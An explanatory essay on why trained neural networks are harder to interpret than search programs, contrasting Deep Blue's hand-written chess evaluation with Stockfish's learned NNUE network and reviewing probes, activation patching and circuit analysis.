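# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret: the numbers inside a network compared with the steps of a search program

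## What a search program and a neural network compute

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts many of those numbers until the outputs are right, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers stand for. Older game-playing programs also use arithmetic, but their builders wrote each step for a purpose and can explain it.

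The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, on a page titled *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Each number that Deep Blue contained or generated stood for one particular thing "and nothing else", and the engineers knew what that thing was. They could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing the number would change the program's play. Yudkowsky and Soares think that work on neural networks has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit that they did not calculate the figure. The fraction is rhetorical, but the comparison provides a usable standard for understanding a network, which is to state completely what a number means and predict correctly what happens when someone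 changes it.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

A chess program needs some way to score a position without looking further ahead, which programmers call an evaluation function. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote one down as an illustration. It amounts to working out a total for each side and subtracting Black's from White's:

total = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (knights + bishops) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

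Weak pawns are those that chess players call doubled, backward or isolated, and the last term counts the moves available to that side. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates. The 200 makes losing the king outweigh everything else, and any large enough number would do. So he knew what each number meant without knowing whether it was the right number. He also knew that the formula misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to capture White's in return, the formula still gives White a nine-point advantage for the queen.

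A minimax search program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth, and applies the evaluation function only to the positions at that depth. It then works back up to the current position. It takes the lowest score where the opponent is to move, assuming the opponent picks the most damaging reply, and the highest score where its own side is to move. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores under the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

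Much of this work turns out to be unnecessary. Take a position with two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, worth 3 and 5 to the program, so A is worth 3. The program turns to B and finds that the opponent's first reply is worth 2. It can stop there: whatever the other replies to B are worth, the opponent can already hold the program to 2, and A guarantees 3. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree, and it always arrives at a move as good as the one that full minimax would find. (Alpha and beta are the scores that the two sides have secured so far.) Every number in the little tree has a sentence that goes with it:

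- The 3 and the 5 under A are the evaluation function's scores for the two positions that the opponent can reach after A.
- The 3 at A is what the program gets from A against the best reply. It is also the current value of alpha.
- The 2 under B is the evaluation function's score for one position.
- The 2 at B is a ceiling: B is worth at most 2, and perhaps much less.
- The 3 at the top is the value of the whole position, as far as this search can see. The moves that lead to it, A and then the reply worth 3, are the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides.

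It would be a mistake to read the 2 at B as the value of B, but the digit alone doesn't show that. The number's meaning comes from the rule that put it there. Knowing the rule also makes it possible to predict what happens when other numbers change. Raising the 5 to 50 would change nothing. Lowering the 3 under A to 1 would reduce A's value to 1, so the program could no longer skip the remaining replies to B and might end up playing B.

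Even so, an engineer cannot tell which move the program will choose without running it. With 36 moves at each turn, a search of two moves by each side ends in about 1.7 million positions. Alpha-beta at its most efficient cuts that to under 3,000, which is still too many to read through comfortably. But the engineer does have a rule that gives the meaning of any number in the program.

### A network layer

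A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and a typical layer computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of h is a neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and its offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. W and b are the network's parameters: training fixes them, and they are the same for every input. The numbers in h are activations, which the network computes afresh each time. Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, as the If Anyone Builds It supplement notes; why the parameters produce those activations is the harder question.

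Without the ReLU, two layers are equivalent to one, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is again a table times x plus a list. One such layer cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. For any formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), but for XOR the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

All of this can be inspected, which is why an essay in Communications of the ACM argues that deep learning is a white box and that the trouble lies in forcing its results into our familiar concepts. OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* instead uses "white box" for Deep Blue, in contrast with today's systems. They disagree mostly about what the term means. Anyone with a copy of a network can see every operation in it, so in that sense it is a white box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this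 but reply that it is the wrong level of description, just as an account of quantum fields doesn't help someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds.

With ReLU, two neurons are enough for XOR. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce a solution in their lecture slides from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Call it the counting network:

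y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here is another solution, the difference network:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Input | Counting network: activations | Output | Difference network: activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the counting network, one neuron holds the number of bits that are on, and the other switches on only when both bits are on, which lowers the output by 2. In the difference network, one neuron switches on when only the first bit is on, the other switches on when only the second bit is on, and the output is their sum. The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which network produced them or what its inner numbers represent.

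This difference matters because it determines what the networks output on inputs other than pairs of bits. At (2, 0), the counting network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2. At (0.5, 0.5), they output 1 and 0, respectively. Testing every pair of bits would not reveal this, because both networks are correct on all of them.

### Three grounds for saying that a number means something

These two networks are easy to read because someone chose round weights for them. A claim about what a number in the middle of a trained network means needs support, and people offer three different kinds: the builders designed the number to stand for something, the number correlates with a property of the input, or changing the number changes the output as we would expect if the claim were true.

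Shannon's formula has meaning by design. A line of code may fail to compute what its author intended, but the code can be checked against that intention. A trained network normally has meaning by design only in its input and output, because its builders decide what the input encodes and what the output is for.

The usual tool for finding correlations is the probe, a small separate model. A researcher runs many inputs through the unchanged network, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict a chosen property from them. In an example from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the network classifies the sentiment of a text and the probe is trained to predict parts of speech. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations carry information about parts of speech.

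A probe's accuracy is harder to judge. The best possible probe for "both bits on" in the difference network is right on three inputs out of four, but a probe that always answers "no" does equally well. The activations at (0,0) and (1,1) are identical, so no probe can tell those inputs apart. The same problem is harder to see in large networks. Probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe may memorise its examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, therefore also trained probes on randomised labels and subtracted that score from the real one. Linear probes, which only weight and add the activations, tended to score clearly higher on the real labels than on the randomised ones, while more flexible probes tended not to.

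A larger problem is that a network may not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose we add a third neuron, ReLU(x₁), to the counting network and give it an output weight of zero. A probe can now read "first bit on" from that neuron without error, even though the neuron has no effect on the output. Evidence from real language models is mixed. When Mario Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for subject-verb agreement, the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not always mean that erasing it greatly reduced the model's performance. Belinkov concludes that probes can show how easily a property can be extracted, but that finding out whether the network uses it requires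 an intervention. Probes also work only for properties that someone thought of beforehand.

Activation patching is such an intervention, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, treats it as the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the activation at one chosen place in the network with the saved one, and measures how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" move. This is repeated for every other place of interest. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the patched part of the network deals with the landmark rather than English grammar.

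The counting network gives an example of a successful prediction. If its second neuron means "both bits are on, so take off 2", then running the input (1,1) with that neuron's activation copied from (0,1) should remove the correction and give 2 instead of 0, and it does. Patching the useless third neuron doesn't change the output, so patching can distinguish neurons that the network uses from those it doesn't, which the probe could not do.

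If copying an activation from one run into another leaves the output unchanged, the activation may still be part of the mechanism. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, instead concludes that the network encoded the relevant information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that switches on only if A and B are both on. Copying the correct value of A into a run where everything else is wrong has no effect, because B is still wrong, but copying a wrong value of A into an otherwise correct run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, the first experiment restores the behaviour and the second has no effect. Researchers therefore have to say which experiment they ran. Copying a correct value into a wrong run tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying a wrong value into a correct run tests whether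 it is *necessary* to maintain it. Some language models also contain backup components that become active when researchers disrupt the main one. In one study, these compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the main component looked less important than it was.

Every patching result also depends on the prompts used. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that depend on which leader is named. It misses the components that make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

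Researchers can combine correlation with intervention. Transluce, an independent lab, recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had another model summarise the results in English. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama answered incorrectly. Some of the most strongly activated neurons had summaries about dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, Llama answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but also remarks in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The experiment is good evidence that those neurons contributed to the error. It doesn't show what else they do, whereas Deep Blue's engineers could say both what a part of their program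 did and that it did nothing else.

Several different interpretations of the same network may all pass causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for circuits, sets of connected parts that do an identifiable job, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also took two different logical procedures for XOR and looked for places in the activations where each might be running, swapping activations and checking that the output changed as the procedure required. Both procedures passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network in 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons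 each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

This is partly because the tests are lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs on its own, regardless of what the deleted parts were doing. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would take those parts into account. They also found fewer interpretations in networks that had to compute several functions at once, and they acknowledge that large language models may differ from toy networks. Still, a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

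One option is to give up on a unique explanation and accept any that predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Classical mechanics offers a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms posit different entities but predict the same result for every experiment. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree on the inputs tested so far and disagree on a new one, where the network's output will contradict at least one of them.

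## Deep Blue: numbers whose meaning was fixed by the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares chose Deep Blue as their example of a program whose engineers understood every number in it, and the engineers documented enough of their work to check this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed the win to several things, including a chess chip they designed, a search that ran on many processors at once, and a complex evaluation function.

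### From the first move to the chips

Deep Blue ran a minimax search with alpha-beta pruning, partly in software and partly in hardware. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, describes a typical search of twelve plies, a ply being one move by one player. One of 30 IBM workstations searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 workstations then searched the next four plies, which multiplied it by about another thousand. The last four plies went to 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The chips also followed captures and some checks past the twelfth ply to avoid scoring a position halfway through an exchange, the problem Shannon had noticed in his own formula.

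The software handled less than one per cent of the positions but about two thirds of the search depth, so it could be selective. In the 1997 match it followed some forcing lines to about 40 plies.

A chip scored the position at the end of a line of moves in up to two stages. "Fast evaluation" took one clock cycle and covered the large terms that were easy to compute, mainly which pieces each side had and where they stood. "Slow evaluation" took eleven cycles because it scanned the board one column at a time for subtler features such as pins and weaknesses around the king. The chip skipped the slow stage when the fast score was so high or so low that the remaining terms were unlikely to matter. At realistic search depths, only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow stage.

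The chip decided whether to skip the slow stage by using an estimate of the score that stage would have produced. Hsu's design used a digital filter to compute this estimate as a kind of running average of the slow scores from positions searched just before. Anyone who found this number in the chip could easily mistake it for an evaluation of the current position. The search result is also easy to misread. Hsu's chips used a form of alpha-beta that determines only whether a position is better or worse than one test value, and repeats the search with another test value if more information is needed. These numbers have exact meanings, but not always the obvious ones, and interpreting them correctly requires Hsu's description of the circuit.

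### A sum of 8,000 patterns

Campbell and colleagues describe the evaluation function as essentially a sum. The chip could detect about 8,000 patterns, each with a value, and the function scored a position by adding the values of the patterns present. Shannon's formula has the same form, with seven terms.

Hsu's list of what slow evaluation covered is made up of familiar chess concepts, such as pins, passed pawns, trapped pieces and a rook on the seventh rank. Some of the values varied with the position. One multiplier, which he calls king-safety relevance, set the importance of a safe king according to the pieces left on the board. Before the king had castled, the chip calculated three safety scores, for castling on the king's side, castling on the queen's side and staying in the centre. It then combined them with weights that depended on how easy it was to castle and on the relative safety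 of the three destinations. A chess player can follow every step of this calculation, even though it is fairly intricate.

### Rooks on files

The table for rooks on files shows how fine the distinctions became. A file is one of the board's eight columns, and a rook usually does more on a file with no pawns in its way. The chip looked up the value of a rook on a file under five headings:

- whether there is an enemy pawn on the file
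- whether something blocks the file
- whether there is a pawn of the rook's own side on the file, and what that pawn can do
- how many rooks are on the file
- how central the file is.

The table has one entry for every combination of settings under the five headings. If each heading had only two settings, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 entries. The table has 192, so at least one heading must have more than two settings. Each ten-bit entry holds a base value and two multipliers for king safety.

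In an imagined position, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on a4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and pawns on b5, f7, g7 and h7. The white pawn in front of the rook can leave the file by capturing the pawn on b5.

| Heading | Setting for White's rook |
|---|---|
| Enemy pawn on the file | None |
| Blockage | None |
| Own pawn on the file | Yes, and it can capture |
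| Number of rooks | One |
| Centrality | Edge of the board |

The five settings pick out one entry. Everything from here to the total is invented, including the way the ten bits divide and the rule for combining the parts. Say that the entry is 0011000100, and that it splits into 001100, 01 and 00. In ordinary numbers, that is a base value of 12 hundredths of a pawn and multipliers of 1 and 0. If the chip's current safety figures for the two kings are 5 and 8, the rook is worth

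12 + (1 × 5) + (0 × 8) = 17

Black's rook stands on an open file near the centre, and its own entry comes to 30. Material is equal. If all the other patterns add up to 6 in White's favour, the total is

0 + 17 − 30 + 6 = −7

or seven hundredths of a pawn in Black's favour.

If Black's pawn moves from b5 to b4, White's pawn can no longer capture it, so the third setting changes and the chip reads a different entry. If that entry is worth 2, the total falls by 15 to −22, not counting any effect of the move on the other patterns.

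An engineer can also work out the effect of editing the table. Raising the base value in the original entry from 12 to 20 adds 8 to the score of every position where White has a rook in exactly that situation, and takes 8 from the score wherever Black does. No other position's score changes. For the evaluation function, then, the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is met almost to the letter: the number has one stated meaning, and the consequences of changing it follow by arithmetic. (A sceptic may say that the understanding lies in labels such as "own pawn on the file" and not in the numbers, an objection that endgame tables make harder to dismiss.)

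### The pawn that could capture

One rule gives a rook some credit for a file that its own pawn still closes, if that pawn is able to capture. Campbell and colleagues single out this rule as critical in game 2 against Kasparov, and the moves suggest why. By move 23, Deep Blue, playing White, had a pawn on a4 that could take Black's pawn on b5. Instead of capturing, it played 24.Ra3 and 25.Rca1, which put both rooks on the a-file behind its pawn. It didn't take Black's pawn until move 36. Without some such rule, the evaluation would have treated the a-file as closed and given Deep Blue little reason to put its rooks there before exchanging pawns.

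A chess columnist in The Independent noted that human players know this plan of doubling the rooks before capturing, and wrote that Deep Blue had worked it out "from first principles". But the builders had written part of the human plan into the table, and their remark suggests that the search found the moves that earned the credit. It would be hard to tell from the moves alone which explanation was right.

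Kasparov was more disturbed by what came next. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) goes through the position with notes by the grandmaster John Nunn. Most people expected 36.Qb6, which could win two pawns, but Black would then push a pawn to e4 and get active play in return. Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5 and, after Black recaptured, 37.Be4, which stopped the pawn. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had intervened. Nunn, more neutrally, wondered whether the cause was very deep analysis or some subtle programming.

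Silver reports that the leading engines of 2015 all chose 36.axb5 too. They also rated 36.Qb6 as perfectly good, as long as White followed it with Be4 and didn't take the second pawn. Human help therefore seems less necessary to explain Deep Blue's move, but this doesn't answer Nunn's question, because a modern engine may choose the same move for different reasons. To answer it, someone would have to follow the lines Deep Blue expected after each of the two moves and compare the patterns that made up its totals for the final positions. The design of the evaluation makes this possible in principle.

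### What the logs record

IBM later published the logs of the games. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, prints extracts and explains how to read them. The logs record the depth reached, the leading moves at each stage of the search, their scores in hundredths of a pawn, and the principal variation.

In game 2, Deep Blue played 26.f4, an aggressive pawn move that the grandmaster Nunn called stunning for a computer. Silver's own extract shows that Deep Blue also considered a quiet bishop move, Bd1, although he says it never considered anything but f4. In the ten-ply search, f4 scored 41 and Bd1 overtook it with 45. In the eleven-ply search, Bd1 fell to 43 and f4 scored 46, and then time ran out. Deep Blue therefore chose f4 by three hundredths of a pawn, and would have played Bd1 if the search had stopped a little earlier. Komodo 8, the 2014 engine that Silver used for comparison, chose Bd1. The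 extract gives the sequence of moves behind f4's final score but doesn't break the score down into patterns.

The last move of the same game, 45.Ra6, was a blunder, and here the log comes closer to showing the cause. Deep Blue scored the move at 162, more than a pawn and a half in its favour, and predicted that Black would exchange queens. Black had a better reply in 45...Qe3, which according to Silver would have saved the game, but Kasparov resigned. Komodo sharply lowered its score for White's position within seconds of being given the move. Silver thinks Deep Blue probably didn't search deep enough. If so, the 162 was, as designed, the best score that this search could find, but it was a poor guide to the position.

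A commenter using the name of Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked with the team, wrote below Silver's 2015 article that the logs show each move as the program's principal variation just before the program played it. The commenter added that only part of the logs is useful, even to the programmers. If the logs can be trusted, they are decent evidence against human intervention in game 2, but they show only that the search preferred a move, not why.

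The builders traced one strange move to a bug. Near the end of game 1, in a losing position, Deep Blue played 44...Rd1, which lost at once. Campbell told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been working on a move to prolong the game, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a random one. He heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, forum user BB+ quotes the fuller account in Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*. The intended move was 44...Rf5. The team recognised the bug because it had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match, and Hoane fixed it that night. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) also cites the book but places the repair after game 4. The passage BB+ quotes is more specific and fits a repair after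 game 1.

The episode suggests that meaningful numbers aren't enough to make a program's behavior self-explanatory. Kasparov's team looked for a chess reason for the move. The builders could find the actual reason because they could compare the move with a record of what the program had calculated and was supposed to play.

### Known meanings, uncertain values

Hsu made the weights of the positional features adjustable from software so that the team could respond to weaknesses that appeared during a match, and the team did change weights between games in 1997. Hsu says this also meant he "didn't need to know how to play chess well"; he only had to know whether a feature was important. He could build a circuit to detect a trapped bishop and let others decide how many hundredths of a pawn to subtract for it. Shannon had similarly known that weak pawns mattered, but not exactly how much, when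 he gave them a weight of 0.5.

Campbell and colleagues say that tuning the weights was difficult because there were so many features, about 8,000. They tuned some of the weights automatically. They set others by hand, including those for pawn shelter (the pawns that protect a king), which turned out to be too low. The builders knew that these weights represented the value of a sheltered king, but they had underestimated that value.

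Automatic tuning might seem to bring Deep Blue closer to a neural network, since a procedure and not a person picks the number. The team had done this before with Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. *DT eval tune*, an account of that work, writes the evaluation of a position P as

E(P) = A₁F₁(P) + A₂F₂(P) + ...

where each F is a feature, such as the number of White's pawns minus the number of Black's, and each A is its weight, in that case the value of a pawn. There were roughly 100 features. The team chose the weights by least squares, a standard method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, using the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that a program that agreed with grandmasters more often did not necessarily play better.

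In this formula, the fitting procedure sets only the As. People wrote the Fs, so F₁ remains a count of pawns whatever value A₁ takes. But training a neural network also determines what its inner neurons respond to. Stockfish, a later chess engine, keeps the search but replaces the hand-written evaluation with a learned one, so training also determines what the numbers inside its evaluation respond to.

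Still, fitting does weaken the claim that a weight means one thing "and nothing else". Suppose two features almost always occur together in the games used for tuning, such as a rook on an open file and control of that file. Weights of 10 and 10 then fit the games about as well as 20 and 0, or 5 and 15. The games determine the sum of the two weights but provide little information about how to divide it. A weight of 0 for control of the file would not show that control is worthless, because the rook's weight would already include its value. The same can happen when people tune by hand, if they adjust one weight to compensate for an error in another. Each feature's label stays accurate, but its weight has to be interpreted together with the others.

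Chess programmers eventually found a better way to check values by playing an enormous number of games. Silver credits Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, with testing each new parameter in tens of thousands of games that lasted three or four seconds each. Others dismissed the idea as madness until Rybka kept beating them. According to Silver, engines then improved more than twice as fast as before. Even though the meanings of the numbers were clear, the most successful way to test their size was to change them and count the wins, which didn't require anyone to explain why a value was right.

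### Predicting the move

The engineers could say how changing a table entry would alter the score of a position. Predicting its effect on Deep Blue's play is much harder, because the move depends on comparisons among billions of such scores. Raising an entry by 8 may change nothing if the best line avoids the pattern or every good line contains it, but it may also change a close choice like the one at move 26, where the margin was 3.

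Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* reports an interview with the builders three weeks after the 1996 match, which Kasparov won against an earlier version of the machine. When IBM's public relations manager suggested that they explain some of its moves, Campbell replied that this was hard because the machine had searched some 20 billion moves. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said it was hard even to record and look at that many positions, so the computer printed only the principal line. By 1997 the machine was searching close to 40 billion positions for each move, which would take more than a thousand years to read at one position a second.

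Running the program first and noting the result doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, and he blamed the parallel search. Campbell and colleagues also describe the 1997 machine's search as non-deterministic. When many processors search at once, small differences in timing can change the order in which results arrive, and therefore what the machine has finished searching when time runs out. Such a difference could have been enough to produce Bd1 at move 26.

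An engineer with a complete record of one search could still, in principle, trace the chosen move back through the minimax comparisons to a position at the end of a line of play, and from there to the table entries that produced its score. Nobody can trace the output of a large neural network back in a comparable way.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Deep Blue's engineers knew what its numbers stood for, although tuning complicates this somewhat. Their further claim, that the effects of changing a number could be predicted, is true of the score and probably of broad tendencies in the play. For example, a higher weight on king safety should make the program take fewer risks with its king. But the claim overstates how predictable particular moves and games were. The builders didn't rely on such predictions. The rules of the 1996 match allowed them to alter the program between games, but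 Campbell told Horgan that they had been very conservative about doing so because they had too little time to test a change thoroughly.

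## Stockfish: the same kind of search with a learned evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop in public. Until 2020 it worked much like Deep Blue. An alpha-beta search looked ahead, and a sum of hand-written chess features scored the positions where the search stopped. The developers then replaced the sum with a small neural network and kept the search. This change is close to an experiment in interpretability, though nobody intended it as one, because most of the program stayed readable while one part became a trained network.

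### Replacing the sum

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists 13 terms in the old evaluation, with names such as mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The code, which the University of Vermont reproduces, computes each term for White, subtracts the same term for Black and adds the difference to a running total. A player could check what each term meant. Mobility, for example, depended on how many safe squares each piece could move to.

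A function like this can include only what somebody can put into words. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder. Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with one of Shredder's moves so that he could fix the evaluation, but the player replied only that "you just don't play like that".

The replacement, NNUE, came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced its addition to the code on 6 August 2020, and version 12 used it by default later that year. At first, Stockfish still used the old function for some positions because it was faster. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change, also made on 6 August, that limited the network to positions where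 material was fairly balanced.

The developers deleted the hand-written function in August 2023, according to project documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. Version 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it. The Stockfish team also added a second network to score easily decided positions quickly. In 2026, version 18 gave the main network extra inputs for threatened pieces. This brought back a human concept, but as an input rather than as a term with its own value.

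### From the board to one number

Each of NNUE's basic inputs is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is White's king on g1 and a white knight on f3?" According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish 14 has a set of 45,056 questions for each king (64 king squares × 64 squares for the other piece × 11 kinds of piece). A chessboard never holds more than 32 pieces, so at most 32 answers in a set are yes.

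The first layer keeps running sums, 256 for each king in the original design that *Stockfish NNUE* describes. Each sum is an offset plus the weights of the inputs that are on. If White's knight moves from f3 to g5 without capturing anything, the program updates a sum in White's set by

new sum = old sum − weight(king g1, knight f3) + weight(king g1, knight g5)

If the old sum is 37 and the weights are, for example, 12 and −5, the new sum is 37 − 12 − 5 = 20. The other pieces haven't moved, so the program doesn't need to add up their weights again. A king move takes more computation because it changes every question in that king's set.

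The sums pass through a ReLU with an upper limit, then through two layers of 32 neurons, and a final layer produces one number. More recent versions have eight alternative stacks of these small layers and use one depending on how many pieces are on the board.

The 12 in the example is added to one particular sum when the king is on g1 and the knight is on f3. Nobody decided what that sum measures. An engineer who raises the weight to 20 knows that the sum rises by 8 in every such position, and can run the network to compute the effect on the score of any given position. But the engineer has no general description of the effect, of the kind Deep Blue's rook table provided, because the upper limit, the ReLUs and the remaining weights come between the sum and the score.

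One route through the network is more like Deep Blue. A shortcut carries a value for each piece directly to the output, and that value depends on the piece's square and the king's. Changing one of these values changes the score by a fixed amount in every position that uses the same input and the same one of the eight stacks.

### What the network learned from, and what it gained

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) explain in *Chess AI* that the first networks were trained to predict the score that a moderately deep search produced using Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. If White can fork two pieces and win a knight in two moves, the hand-written evaluation of the position before the fork may give no credit for the knight, but a short search using the same evaluation will. The network therefore learned to predict some of what a search would find, which helps to explain how it could outplay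 the evaluation it learned from.

The Stockfish team reports that by version 18 it was training the network on more than 100 billion positions with evaluation data from Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger neural network. Nobody can read these evaluations term by term, whereas the original training targets were sums of named terms, calculated at the end of a search.

The project measures strength on Fishtest, its system for playing large numbers of test games. In the first published test, the program with the network played 60,000 games against the program with the old evaluation, at ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move. It won 24,193 and lost 8,543. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 63 per cent, which is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. A second test, with 40,000 games and more computing power, gave a lead of 89 points. The program with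 the network won even though the network halved the number of positions it searched per second (Copeland, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*).

Later comparisons show larger gains but are harder to interpret. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, ran Stockfish 16 with its hand-written evaluation in 14,000 games against 14 opponents. The normal version, which uses the network, was rated 295 points higher. Jörg Oster objected in the same discussion that the developers had been improving the search with the network in mind, so the difference included the effects of both the network and the search changes.

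He is probably right. Another participant pointed out that Pohl's list rates "Stockfish final HCE" at 3470 and Stockfish 16 with the hand-written evaluation at 3484. If "Stockfish final HCE" is the last version before the network, as its name suggests, then about three years of work on the search added only 14 points with the old evaluation. The 2020 tests are closer to a controlled experiment, and they gave a figure of about 90 points.

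### What the evaluation command prints

Stockfish has a command, `eval`, that scores a position without searching. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) preserves an example of its output from the period when the program contained both evaluations. Black is a pawn up in the position and has the move. The old function printed each term twice, once with middlegame values and once with endgame values, and the program then blended the two. These are some of the lines, with positive numbers favouring White:

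| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |

In the table, Black's extra material, more dangerous passed pawn and stronger threats outweigh White's more mobile pieces, giving a final figure of −1.00. The network put White ahead by 1.54. Its breakdown had only two parts, −0.57 for "material" and +2.12 for "positional" (the sum is slightly off because of rounding). The material number comes from the shortcut and the positional number from the small layers, so the +2.12 combines nearly everything a player would want explained.

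Even these two labels need some care, because they name routes through the network, and training determined how much of a rook's value goes through each. As with two of Deep Blue's features that usually occur together, the total is well determined but the split isn't.

The command also printed a value for every piece except the kings. It calculated each value by removing the piece and running the network again. White's queen was worth 12.4 and Black's only 5.04. Black's two bishops were worth 3.32 and 1.62. Black's pawn on h4 counted 1.17 in White's favour. That pawn stands between Black's rook and White's king, so without it the network was scoring an impossible position, with White in check and Black to move.

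The table of terms is now gone. Hugging Face's *nnue misc*, a copy of a recent source file, still has the code that removes pieces one at a time. In the copy at ISIP, the function behind `eval` gets its scores only from the network.

### Recovering values from outside

The piece values in the 2021 printout don't add up to the network's score, so they don't replace the old terms. They total about +16 when Black's are counted against White's, while the network's score was +1.54. Removing a term from a plain sum shows exactly what it contributed, but in the network each piece's effect depends on which others are present.

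Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), gets values that do add up by averaging over the orders in which the pieces could be placed on the board. In his simplest example, White has two rooks, Black has a queen, and Stockfish 17.1 rates the position as equal. He converts the engine's scores into winning chances for White:

- With only the kings on the board the chance is 50 per cent, and adding the queen first lowers it to 1.7. Two of the six possible orders begin this way.
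- With one rook already there, adding the queen lowers it from 98.3 to 27.7, or from 98.0 to 28.3, depending on which rook it is. Each happens in one order.
- With both rooks there, adding the queen lowers it from 99.7 to 50. This happens in two orders.

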